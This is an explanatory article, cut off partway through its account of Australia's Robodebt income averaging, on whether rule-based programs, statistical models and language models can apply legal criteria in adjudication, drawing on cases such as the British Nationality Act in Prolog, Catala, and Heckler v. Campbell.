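# Rule-Based and Statistical Decision-Making in Adjudication, and Whether Automated Systems Can Replicate Legal Criteria

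## What is the difference between deciding by rule and deciding by statistics?

Adjudication means deciding a particular person's rights or duties by finding facts and applying legal criteria to them. Courts and tribunals do this, as do government agencies that handle taxes, visas, pensions and benefits. A legal criterion is a condition that the law makes decisive, such as "resident", "disabled" or "reasonable". Governments began giving computers part of this work in the mid-1980s, according to *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023), a paper on software at the Dutch tax administration. Computers were consistent, cheap and quick. Whether they can do the work as the law requires depends a good deal on how they reach an answer.

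Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2019), writing in the *Modern Law Review*, distinguish between pre-programmed rules, as in the expert systems of the 1980s, and predictive inferencing, in which a computer derives rules from historic data, for example by supervised machine learning (learning from past cases that already carry an outcome). Either way the computer applies something one could call a rule. A person writes a pre-programmed rule from their reading of the law, whereas an algorithm extracts a predictive rule from the record of what officials have done, and nobody may ever have put that rule into words. Huggins (2021) adopts the same division, and takes from Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman a definition of "automated system" wide enough to cover software that does only part of an official's job.

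### What an adjudicator does

An official deciding a benefit claim has five tasks. She finds the facts, such as who lives in the flat and what the claimant earned in March. She interprets the criterion, for instance by settling whether "income" includes a travel refund. She applies the criterion to the facts, gives reasons, and leaves the claimant a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision. In practice the steps overlap, since nobody knows which facts matter before reading the criterion. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas divides a judge's work in much the same way, and he treats giving reasons and hearing the parties as central to it.

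How much interpretation a provision needs depends on how it is drafted. In the narrower sense lawyers use, a rule fixes the result once the decision-maker has found specified facts. A speed limit is a rule, because a driver doing 61 in a 60 zone has broken it however empty the road is. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves evaluation to the decision-maker, so two honest judges may evaluate the same driving differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules are easy to write as code, and that a provision calling for judgement needs a human decision-maker.

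The distinction between deciding by rule and deciding by statistics is less clear than it looks, because rules are written in general words. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of such words in cases that the rule's drafters did not foresee. His example, from a 1958 debate with the American jurist Lon Fuller, is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. In the passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* reproduces, Hart treats a car as plainly forbidden and lists bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes as doubtful. He called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, applies the example to a scooter. The rider reasons that the ban probably covers only vehicles that endanger passers-by, and rides in. A police officer, equally correct about the facts, takes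 the rule to cover scooters and issues a fine.

Legal theorists disagree about how far this doubt extends. Fuller thought it reached a rule's core as well. He imagined a working military truck placed on a pedestal as a war memorial and insisted, as *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts, that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) argues that Hart and his followers were wrong to think that law necessarily has more open texture than the language in which legislators write it, and that every legal rule must therefore stay open to unforeseen exceptions. If Schauer is right, software that follows a rule's words will often be following the law, but if Fuller is right, it also needs some account of the rule's purpose. In either case, the software will return an answer for the scooter, because someone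 had to decide in advance whether scooters count as vehicles.

### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system is a program that applies conditions people wrote in advance. The Dutch tax administration writes its conditions in Regelspraak, a specialised language that lawyers can read and a computer can run. The same inputs always give the same output. Analysts still have to interpret each condition, but they do so once, and the program then applies their interpretation to everybody.

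A statistical model learns patterns from past data and uses them to give a new case a probability or score. Its training data is in effect a table, with a row for each past claim, a column for each recorded feature (such as income, age or address) and a last column for the outcome. Training adjusts the model's weights until its scores come close to the recorded outcomes. The model never receives the text of the statute, so the law influences it only through past decisions, which also reflect the mistakes and habits of the officials who made them.

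A large language model is also statistical in origin. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text, mostly by having it predict the next fragment of a passage, and no lawyer writes conditions into it. But unlike a model that accepts only a row of features, it can take the rule itself as an input. A user can paste in the statutory provision and the claimant's file and ask for a reasoned decision. Testing is needed to find out whether the pasted rule then controls the answer.

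The systems divide up the steps of adjudication quite differently:

| Step | Rule-based system | Statistical model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the facts | Accepts what a form or database supplies | Accepts the same, plus any other recorded feature | Can extract facts from letters and files |
| Interpret the criterion | Analysts did this beforehand, for all cases | Omits it | Writes an interpretation for each case |
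| Apply the criterion | Does this exactly | Gives a score instead | Writes out an application, which may contain errors |
| Give reasons | Can name the condition that failed | Can at most list influential features | Writes reasons, which may not have produced the result |
| Allow an appeal | Needs an outside body | Needs an outside body | Needs an outside body |

### One claim, two answers

In a fictitious example, a person qualifies for housing benefit if she lives alone and her monthly income is no more than €1,500. The claimant lives alone and earns €1,501 a month.

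A rule-based program checks both conditions, finds the income condition false and returns a refusal. The refusal means that the claim fails on income, given the facts in the database and the conditions in the code. A claimant €900 over the limit would get the same output. One document is enough to prove the refusal wrong. The payroll figure may include a €20 travel refund that the statute excludes, so that her income was really €1,481. Or the statute may average income over three months, while the programmer used only the latest month. It's also possible that the facts and the code are both right, and the refusal is correct but harsh.

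The agency trained the statistical model on 1,000 past claims, with income in bands of €100, and for the same claimant the model returns 0.82. That figure comes from the 200 past claimants who lived alone and fell in her band, €1,450 to €1,549, of whom officials paid 164. So the score is the share of recorded claimants resembling her who got the benefit, not the share of the conditions she meets. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the British data protection regulator, describes such outputs as "statistically informed guesses" and tells organisations to record them as such, not as facts.

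Officials paid the 164 claimants in the band who earned €1,500 or less and refused the 36 who earned more. The score is exactly right about the group, but it is badly wrong as a guide to this claimant's entitlement, because she has none under the statute.

A single refusal could not show that a score of 0.82 was wrong, because that score allows for 18 refusals in every 100 claims. The agency would have to collect many new claims that scored about 0.82 and count the awards. Out of 100 such claims, chance could explain anything from roughly 74 to 90 awards, but 60 would show that something had gone wrong. Even a count within that range would show only that the model matches what officials do. If officials had misread "lives alone" for years, the model would reproduce their mistake and still look accurate. The ICO also warns of drift, the loss of accuracy as the population changes. A change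 in the law has a similar effect. If the legislature raised the limit to €1,600, a programmer could update a rule-based system by editing one line, but the statistical model would need enough new awards to learn from.

With finer data and enough claims close to the limit, a model might locate the limit almost to the euro. But someone must still choose a cut-off to turn its scores into decisions. If the agency pays everyone who scores above 0.5, a number the statute doesn't mention, it pays all 200 people in the band, including the 36 who don't qualify. If those are its only errors, it has decided 964 of the 1,000 claims correctly.

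A claimant can appeal against the program's refusal by disputing the income figure, the meaning of "income", or whether the code matches the statute. It is less clear what she could dispute in a score. Suppose a second claimant earns €1,200 and lives alone, but scores 0.30 because the model also uses postcodes and officials refused most past claims from hers. She can correct a wrong postcode. If the postcode is right, she has no failed condition to dispute, and her best argument is that the score was never a legal ground for refusing anyone. She can only argue this if she knows that a score was used. In California's food-aid programme, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), the notice of decision is often the only publicly visible justification for how the agency applied the eligibility rules.

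### Results, grounds and procedure

Three tests of whether a system replicates legal criteria follow from this. The results test is whether it reaches the same outcomes as the law. The grounds test is whether it reaches them for the law's reasons. The procedure test is whether the affected person can take part in the decision and contest it, which is the concern of due process.

Some lawyers would judge an AI's decisions only by their results. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes accepting an AI judge once its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas quotes his maxim as "consider the output, not the method". Tasioulas replies that a decision can conform to a rule without being guided by it, and he calls such a decision "coincidentally congruent" with the law. A litigant has reason to want more than this, because a decision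 that matches the rule by coincidence gives no assurance that the next one will. Tasioulas's reply loses its force if the law is simply what courts will do, as the prediction theory of law holds.

A statistical system can decide most cases correctly without applying all the legal criteria. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) trained small neural networks on 2,400 artificial claims for an invented benefit, which paid pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. Eligibility had six conditions. The networks were about 99 percent accurate on ordinary test claims. They were then tested on claims that satisfied every condition except possibly one. Accuracy was 50 to 53 percent when that condition was pension age, and 50 percent, the same as guessing, when it was distance from the hospital. This happened because ineligible claimants in the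 training data failed about four conditions each on average, so a network could ignore two of the six and still reject nearly all of them.

Better training data largely fixed this. With 50,000 training claims, in which each ineligible person failed exactly one condition, the single-condition scores rose to around 97 or 98 percent. The networks were small and the data tidy, so these percentages won't carry over to a real agency. Also, anyone who can build such claims has already written the rule down, and could simply run it instead of training a network.

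A neater check is possible for a system that takes the rule as text, which is to change only the rule and keep the facts the same. In the housing case, this would mean raising the limit in the pasted statute to €1,600 and seeing whether the refusal becomes an award. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a model tested on pairs of situations that differed by a single condition. The model answered correctly for both situations in 98.7 percent of the pairs. The paper does not call this rule-following, because the check with a changed rule had not yet been run.

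*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on American tax law. On yes-or-no questions that needed arithmetic, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 98 to 73 percent when the researchers altered the numbers in both the statute and the cases. When GPT-5 only translated the facts into code and a conventional program applied the altered statute, accuracy stayed at 95 percent. Part of the fall may have occurred because the false statements in the altered set missed the correct tax by only 1 to 5 percent, which could make them harder to detect. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, have since had successors, so the figures are dated and don't show the limit of what language models can do.

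A model that gives consistent results may still change over time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), who work for Aethis, a company that builds a competing rule engine, found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on an insurance test rose from 96.6 to 100 percent between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and model name. Although this change was an improvement, an agency that had tested the model in March would have been running something different in April without knowing it.

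Passing the grounds test does not guarantee a fair procedure either. The housing program refuses the claimant on the ground in the statute, but it may do so before she has seen the payroll figure or had a chance to explain the refund. Tasioulas concedes that old-fashioned rule-based software might overcome the difficulty of explaining decisions. He still objects that a judge commits to a decision and can answer for it to the person it binds, whereas a system's designers answer only diffusely for all its outputs together. Volokh values a judge's personal responsibility only as a means to sound results, so on his view nothing of value would be lost if a program that was right more often replaced the judge.

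A hearing before a human being does not guarantee the right result either. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases that were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent.

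## Can a statute be written as a computer program?

Programmers have been turning statutes into working software for more than forty years, and many of these programs run well and give sensible answers. In the 1980s, some people expected such programs to replace lawyers. *The Devil in the Detail*, by Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues, recalls those hopes and points out that a computer can trace chains of consequences through the law only after people have agreed on how to interpret it, which they often haven't.

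### The British Nationality Act

In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student working with the logic programming group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The group chose this Act because it consists largely of definitions, refers little to other law, and was so new that no court decisions had yet complicated it.

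The program ran in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and if-then clauses and leaves the computer to search for a proof. Each clause has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified notation:

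```
citizen(P, D, "1(1)")   if  born_in_UK(P)
                        and born_on(P, D)
                        and D is 1 January 1983 or later
                        and qualifying_parent(P, D)

qualifying_parent(P, D) if  parent(X, P) and british_citizen(X, D)
qualifying_parent(P, D) if  parent(X, P) and settled_in_UK(X, D)
```

P and X stand for any person and D for any date. The two shorter clauses express the statute's "or". Prolog tries the first, and if that fails it tries the second.

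In the worked example, a user wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog starts from the conclusion and works backwards, turning each condition into a smaller question. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, after the Act took effect, so only the parent condition remains. The user names William as the father. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) can't have made him a citizen. The program then tries section 11(1), which deals with people who already had a connection with the country when the Act began. On 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with a right to live in Britain. He therefore became a British citizen the next day and was one when Peter was born, so Peter was a citizen from birth. A last clause checks that Peter is alive and has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship.

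When the program prompts for the father's name, the user can type "why" to see which clause requires it. After the program gives its answer, the user can type "how" to see the clauses and facts that led to it. As long as the clauses match the Act, the program passes the grounds test, because each step is a condition that Parliament set.

Getting the clauses to match the statute took much revision. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register later, but only if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2), so each clause had to record the subsection and date by which a person became a citizen. Section 50(9) treats a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry later. "X is a parent of Y" therefore had to become "X is a parent of Y on date Z", and every clause that mentioned parents changed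 with it. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error for existing legislation. They compared the work to choosing axioms in mathematics, where one can prove that a theorem follows from the axioms but can't prove as rigorously that the axioms are the right ones. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, makes the same point about legal software in general. The machine can't reason about law, so the programmer has to make sure that the code captures the "letter and intent of the law".

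The Act also contains standards such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumes that the person meets them and makes its answer conditional, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. Similarly, where the Home Secretary may extend a time limit in special circumstances, an extra clause applies if the Home Secretary has decided to do so. People must still decide whether the standards are met and whether to extend the limit. Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning.

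### What nobody can prove

The hardest passage to code was a short one about abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom is presumed, "unless the contrary is shown", to have been born there to a parent who qualifies under section 1(1), and is therefore a citizen.

Ordinary Prolog has no way to state that something is false. It treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it has failed, which logicians call negation as failure. People read a railway timetable the same way. If it lists no train at 9.40, they conclude that there isn't one. The method is sound when the list is complete, and it suits most statutory exceptions. If nothing shows that an exception covers Peter, the program may assume that it doesn't.

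Consider what happens to a baby found on a doorstep, whose parents nobody can identify, if the programmer uses this kind of negation throughout:

1. The program tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It knows of no parent at all, so the proof fails.
2. It treats the failure as establishing that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. That counts as showing the contrary. The presumption falls away, and the program doesn't recognise the baby as a citizen under section 1(2).

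Parliament intended the opposite, since the presumption is there for babies whose parents are unknown. The code treats a lack of proof that the parents qualify as proof that they don't. In legal terms, it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The cause is a single "not", which means something different in Prolog than in the statute.

Sergot and colleagues fixed this by replacing the negative condition with facts that someone can positively establish. The presumption now fails only if the baby was born abroad or before the Act took effect, or if both parents have been identified and neither qualifies. The user supplies the last finding, because defining "not a British citizen" in full would have meant working through nearly every route to citizenship in the Act. They call this "not entirely satisfactory", though good enough for most practical purposes.

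The program still had to resolve two legal questions. The first was when the baby becomes a citizen. A literal reading points to the date of birth, but nobody knows that date exactly, so the group chose the day the baby was found. The second was what happens if the parents turn up later and prove not to qualify. Under the program's logic, the child was never entitled to citizenship and the earlier conclusion has to be withdrawn. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this and thought its drafters had not foreseen it. A court would hear argument on whether someone can lose a nationality in this way, whereas a program gives a different answer once the user enters the new facts.

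### Exceptions, and "rules as code"

Statutes usually state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others, sometimes many pages away. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues introduced in 2021 and developed at Inria, the French computer science institute, follows the same arrangement. The programmer copies in the text of the law and writes the code for each passage beneath it, so that a lawyer can check the code against the law. The programmer can give a value a base definition, then add exceptions to it in any later passage.

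Suppose article 4 of the housing benefit law in the earlier example sets the income limit at €1,500, article 9 raises it to €1,800 for disabled claimants, and article 15 lowers it to €1,300 for students. Catala checks the exceptions first. If one applies, its limit replaces the general one, and if neither does, the limit is €1,500. A disabled student meets both, so unless the code ranks one article above the other, the program stops and reports a conflict, which someone with legal authority can then resolve. In an ordinary programming language, the student would get whichever limit the programmer happened to test first, and perhaps nobody would notice that the law had left the question open.

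*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) uses Deontic Defeasible Logic, which handles exceptions by letting a coder rank one rule over another. When two unranked rules conflict, the logic draws no conclusion. A coder can also mark conclusions as obligations or permissions. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code. Its designers wanted it to follow the law "section by section, clause by clause" as well as reach the same totals.

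Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on the French family benefits and found an error in the official implementation. They also proved that the main steps by which Catala translates its code into executable software are correct. The headline of Discover's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* refers to that proof. But the proof applies only after the Catala code has been written, so it can't show that the lawyer and the programmer understood article 9.

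Governments took up the idea under the name "rules as code". When the Imperial College group showed its program to Home Office officials in January 1984, they remarked that a coded version could help people draft legislation as well as apply it. A New Zealand government team tried this in 2018, rewriting parts of the law on holiday pay and local property tax rebates as text and code together. The team found that legislation is hard to code if it wasn't drafted with code in mind. In 2020 New South Wales published a coded version of its community gaming regulation, which lets a charity check online which rules apply to its raffle. In France, a public simulator built on the open-source project OpenFisca estimates which benefits a household could claim, and the Dutch tax administration uses its Regelspraak rules in daily work.

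These projects have produced useful but rather modest tools: calculators, eligibility checks, and a way to find contradictions in a draft while it can still be changed. The printed text has generally remained the law. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins et al., 2024) reports that coders once saw the work as more or less literal translation, but that researchers have recently questioned this view. Commercial software may not start from the statute. Sarah Lawsky, an American law professor, points out in *Communications of the ACM* that programs such as TurboTax encode the government's tax forms, which are not law. Officials interpreted the statute when they designed the forms, and the software copies their interpretation.

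Some logicians would like to end the mismatch by changing what counts as the law. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have driven and rested. Computers check the records automatically, and where the regulation is unclear, the programmers decide what is legal. The paper therefore argues that such regulations should be as precise as mathematics, and discusses making the algorithm itself the official law. That would remove any doubt about whether the text or the code prevails. But a driver fined because of a programming error would have committed an offence, since the error would be part of the law, and few of the legislators who voted for the algorithm would have been able to read it.

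### Arguing from precedent

Much of the law is found in earlier decisions, which if-then clauses represent poorly because a judge may treat any difference between two cases as important. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s to generate arguments about trade secrets, instead described each case by a set of "dimensions", features that make one side's position stronger or weaker. One was the number of outsiders to whom the company had disclosed its secret, since each disclosure helps the defendant. Later programs simplified dimensions into factors that are either present or absent.

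HYPO compared a new dispute with its stored precedents and treated one precedent as closer than another if it shared with the dispute every relevant feature that the other did, and at least one more. It then built an argument in three steps. For example, a company might sue a rival for hiring away an engineer. The company had told four outsiders about its process, but it had made the engineer sign a confidentiality agreement. For the company, HYPO would cite a precedent in which a plaintiff with such an agreement won. For the rival, it would point out that the earlier plaintiff had told nobody, and cite another case in which a plaintiff who disclosed the secret lost. For the company's reply, it would point out that this second plaintiff had told hundreds of people and had no agreement.

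The program stopped there, giving the best arguments it could find for each side but no verdict. That was sensible, because trade secret law doesn't fix how many disclosures outweigh a signed agreement. But someone had to choose the dimensions and describe every precedent in those terms, and a feature the coder left out could not appear in any argument. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023, updated with work up to July 2026) includes a test that gives language models the same three-move exercise and checks whether they use the factors faithfully and refrain from arguing when told to.

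### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues used speed limits, which are about as clear as law gets, to test how much interpretation programmers add when they turn a law into code. They recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and matched it with the limits along the road. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, 52 programmers, each working alone, then wrote software to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Every program received the same data, but the results ranged from no tickets to a separate ticket for each sensor reading above the limit.

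The programmers were computer science students at West Point, and they had two weeks. The researchers divided them into three groups. One had to enforce the letter of the law, another had to enforce its intent, and the third worked from a written specification. A computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed the specification for accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Programs that enforced the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

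Most of the variation came from questions that don't arise when an officer with a speed gun stops one car. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver is over the limit for ten minutes, has she committed one offence or 600? If she drops to the limit for two seconds on a bend, does a second offence begin when she speeds up again? Some programmers allowed a few miles per hour of tolerance, as police officers usually do, and others allowed none. Tolerance mattered even for a careful driver, because the test car went over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit.

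The students had no legal training and two of the groups had little guidance, so the range of results, from none to hundreds, reflects unsupervised coding more than what a competent agency would produce. But a lawyer could not have looked up the number of offences, because the speed limit alone did not determine it. Someone has to choose an answer before the program can run. Once coded, that choice applies to every driver alike, which makes it consistent but also easy to mistake for the law itself. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later article by the same four researchers, objects that the programmer must settle every question of context in advance, so nobody is left to soften a result that turns out to be unjust.

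Police leniency is arguably arbitrary too, and drivers might be better off with a published tolerance of five miles per hour than with one that depends on an officer's mood. That is a good reason to write the tolerance down, but it also implies that somebody with the authority to make rules should choose it. The researchers reached a similar conclusion, recommending a body to set standards for automated enforcement and code that the public can examine. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that when the students were asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

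### Lawyers who code

People with legal training can also differ widely in how they code a statute. In a 2020 experiment in Australia by Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues, three legally trained research assistants separately coded four sections of the Copyright Act on using a work for purposes such as study, news reporting or parody. They wrote in a language based on Defeasible Deontic Logic, whose basic statements, such as "the purpose is research", are called atoms. On average, two coders shared 4 percent of their atoms and none of their rules. In *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about that year's conference on AI and law, gauntlet173 (2021) praised the experiment for giving the technology to legal experts to see how differently they would use it.

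In the second week, the three coders spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of atoms, and then each coded three other sections of the Act alone. The overlap rose to 58 percent for atoms but reached only 1 percent for rules. After the researchers tidied the files, for example by correcting names and tenses, these figures rose to 85 percent and 39 percent.

These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because the comparison matched the text of the programs, and two differently written programs can be logically identical. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, and another may split it into two. In this experiment, one assistant treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another made a separate condition for each. With only three coders, and different sections in the two weeks, the results are weak evidence about coders in general, but they do suggest that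 agreeing on vocabulary is easier than agreeing on structure. The researchers also found differences that tidying the code could not resolve, because the coders had read the statute differently. In Australia, only a court can settle such a difference with final authority, so even a careful program remains one reading of the Act.

Teaming legal experts with programmers doesn't guarantee a better program. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) reported early results from a study in which legal and computing experts, alone or in teams, built tools to advise ordinary people on whether a statute applied to them. The experts' understanding of the task varied considerably. In the completed study, fifteen teams coded a bankruptcy statute, and six of them included legal experts. Most of the tools gave wrong advice, often by applying a harsher standard than the statute does, and the participants didn't notice.

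These experiments show that programmers do much of the interpretation while writing the code, often without anyone recognising it as interpretation. A judge who reads "income" narrowly has to defend that reading in a published decision, but a programmer who does the same may leave no trace except a column name. A coding error also affects everyone whose case depends on that line, as when the Australian government's Robodebt scheme produced hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts.

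### Adding a language model

Coding a statute by hand is slow. Sadri coded 50 pages in two months, roughly one page per working day, and someone still had to type in the facts. Language models can do both jobs. A model can translate the statute into code once, and lawyers can review the code before anybody relies on it. A model can also extract the facts from each claimant's letters and forms, and a logic engine such as Prolog then combines them with the coded statute to deduce the result. The engine makes no mistakes in logic, and anyone can inspect the facts and clauses it used.

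The standard test for these hybrids is SARA, which Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme published in 2020. It contains nine slightly edited sections of American tax law and 376 short invented cases. In 276 of the cases, the task is to decide whether a given conclusion about a taxpayer follows from the statute. In the other 100, it is to calculate the tax owed. The researchers also translated the nine sections into Prolog by hand. Their program solved every case, while the language software of the time did poorly. The deduction is therefore easy once the facts and the statute are correctly written in code, but translating them from ordinary English remains hard.

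In 2025 William Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme connected modern language models to a Prolog engine and tested several versions on SARA's tax calculations. The combined systems did far better when they were given a coded version of the statute and similar cases already translated into Prolog as examples. The researchers also estimated what errors would cost, using the penalties that real taxpayers face. With the best version, the estimated cost per taxpayer was well below the $270 that the average American spends on filing a return.

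SARA has been public for years, so its cases may be in a newer model's training data. This is one reason to alter the statute, as Kordjamshidi and colleagues did in the tax experiment described earlier. Their result favours the hybrid, but the conventional program already contained the altered law, so the test didn't show whether GPT-5 could have coded the new statute itself.

When a model does code the statute, it faces the same choices as the West Point students, and it may well choose differently each time it is run. An agency could use this variation by having a model code the same section twenty times, running all twenty programs on the same invented cases, and sending a lawyer every case on which they disagree. The agency could learn less from agreement, because one model can make the same misreading in all twenty programs. The model also needs the right text. Sun and colleagues warn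 that retrieving a relevant legal source doesn't establish that it is binding or still in force, and a logic engine will draw valid conclusions even from a repealed section.

A logic engine can also check decisions that another system has already made. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) coded the eligibility rules for California's food-aid programme and used a solver to test whether the explanation given to a claimant was consistent with them. This is a less ambitious use than deciding the claim, and a mistake does less harm because a flagged notice can go to a human official.

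### How small errors add up

A logic engine passes on any errors in its inputs. Suppose entitlement to a benefit depends on eight findings, such as age, residence, income and savings, and a language model gets each one right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.97 to the eighth power, or about 78 percent. To get all eight right in 95 percent of files, the model would need to be about 99.4 percent accurate on each.

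Errors are rarely independent in practice. A badly scanned letter may spoil several findings at once, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer files. If all the errors fell in the same files, 97 percent of files would be entirely correct. If no two errors fell in the same file, the figure would be 76 percent. An agency can't work out the actual figure from the accuracy of the separate findings, so it has to check whole files.

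These errors also don't fall evenly on claimants. Suppose a claimant must satisfy all eight conditions, and each error turns a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. Among 1,000 people entitled to the benefit, about 216 would be wrongly refused, because one mistake is enough to defeat a valid claim. Among 1,000 people who fail exactly one condition, only about 24 would receive the benefit by mistake, because the model would have to get that finding wrong and the other seven right. A test set made up mostly of ineligible claimants would therefore make this system look very accurate.

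The agency can reduce the damage by having an official check every finding that leads to a refusal, which takes much less work than rereading every file. It could also send the claimant the list of eight findings with the decision. She is probably a better source on her own age, address and income than any model, and she needs no knowledge of logic to spot a mistake in the list.

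## What happened when agencies decided benefit claims by fixed rules?

Benefit agencies have decided claims by fixed rules on a very large scale. American courts accepted a printed table for disability claims, which officials still use. Two automated schemes, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, ended in settlements after agencies pursued large numbers of people for money they did not owe.

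### A table that courts accepted

Under the US Social Security Act, a person is disabled if a medical condition keeps her from her previous work and, considering her age, education and experience, from any other substantial work in the national economy. That work need not be near her home or currently available. Until 1978, vocational experts usually testified at hearings about whether such work existed, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced most of this testimony with tables, which now form the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404—Medical-Vocational Guidelines*.

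An official turns to the tables only after deciding that the claimant cannot do her old job and that her condition is not severe enough to qualify on medical grounds alone. He then makes four findings. The claimant's physical capacity (sedentary, light or medium work, for example) determines which table applies, and her age, education and work experience determine the row. Each row ends in "disabled" or "not disabled". These are the results for people who can read, have a limited education and have done only unskilled work:

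| Age | Can do sedentary work at most | Can do light work at most |
|---|---|---|
| 45–49 | Not disabled (rule 201.18) | Not disabled (rule 202.17) |
| 50–54 | Disabled (rule 201.09) | Not disabled (rule 202.10) |
| 55 and over | Disabled (rule 201.01) | Disabled (rule 202.01) |

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, applied for benefits in 1979. She was 52, with a limited education and a history of unskilled jobs. The administrative law judge, an official who hears appeals within the agency, found that she could still do light work, so he denied her claim under rule 202.10. If he had found that she could do only sedentary work, she would have qualified as disabled under rule 201.09. Light work involves frequently lifting 10 pounds and sometimes up to 20, so her claim depended largely on whether she could lift more than 10 pounds.

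A federal appeals court reversed the refusal because the agency had not named any specific jobs that Campbell could do, which left her no real chance to show that she couldn't do them. The agency appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, and in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) all nine justices agreed that the tables were valid. Justice Powell wrote that the agency had to decide what Campbell herself could do from evidence at a hearing, because that was a fact about her. But the number of jobs that exist for people with given abilities is the same for every claimant, he reasoned, so the agency could settle it once, in a regulation, "as fairly" as by calling an expert each time. Powell also mentioned the workload of about 2.3 million disability claims filed in the 1981 fiscal year, more than a quarter of a million of which required a hearing.

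The tables survived partly because they left much to be decided in each case. A claimant may dispute any of the four findings. A rule decides the case only if all four findings match it. Otherwise the official must weigh all the evidence. The tables measure strength, so they cannot by themselves justify refusing someone whose only impairment is mental or sensory. Judges must not apply the age bands mechanically in borderline cases, such as when a claimant is a few weeks short of 50. The tables also do well on the grounds test, since their columns are the factors Congress listed in the Act.

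In Campbell's case, the fault lay in the facts the judge used when he applied the table. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". The judge dismissed another doctor's report that she could lift only up to 10 pounds, saying it had no basis. When Campbell, who had no lawyer and spoke limited English, told the judge that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, he replied "Uh-huh" and changed the subject. Justice Brennan agreed with the ruling but wrote separately that the judge had neglected his duty to inquire. The judge had not even asked how she did her shopping. Justice Marshall would have sent the case back because nobody had told Campbell that her capacity for light work was the central issue. By then the agency had found her disabled on a later application, after considering emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

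The tables rely on general facts that can go out of date. The appeals court's ruling in Campbell's case referred to about 1,600 types of light work. The current regulation still gives about 1,600 unskilled light and sedentary occupations and relies on a Labor Department dictionary of occupations last revised in 1991. A claimant can't reopen that count at her own hearing, so the agency has to keep it current.

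### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings as they go. The tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The department's software divided each figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the recipient had reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) calls this "income averaging".

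Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in total. Then her job ends, and she claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings.

1. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year, which is correct.
2. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns A$500 to each.
3. In each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, she appears to have hidden A$500, or A$6,500 in all.
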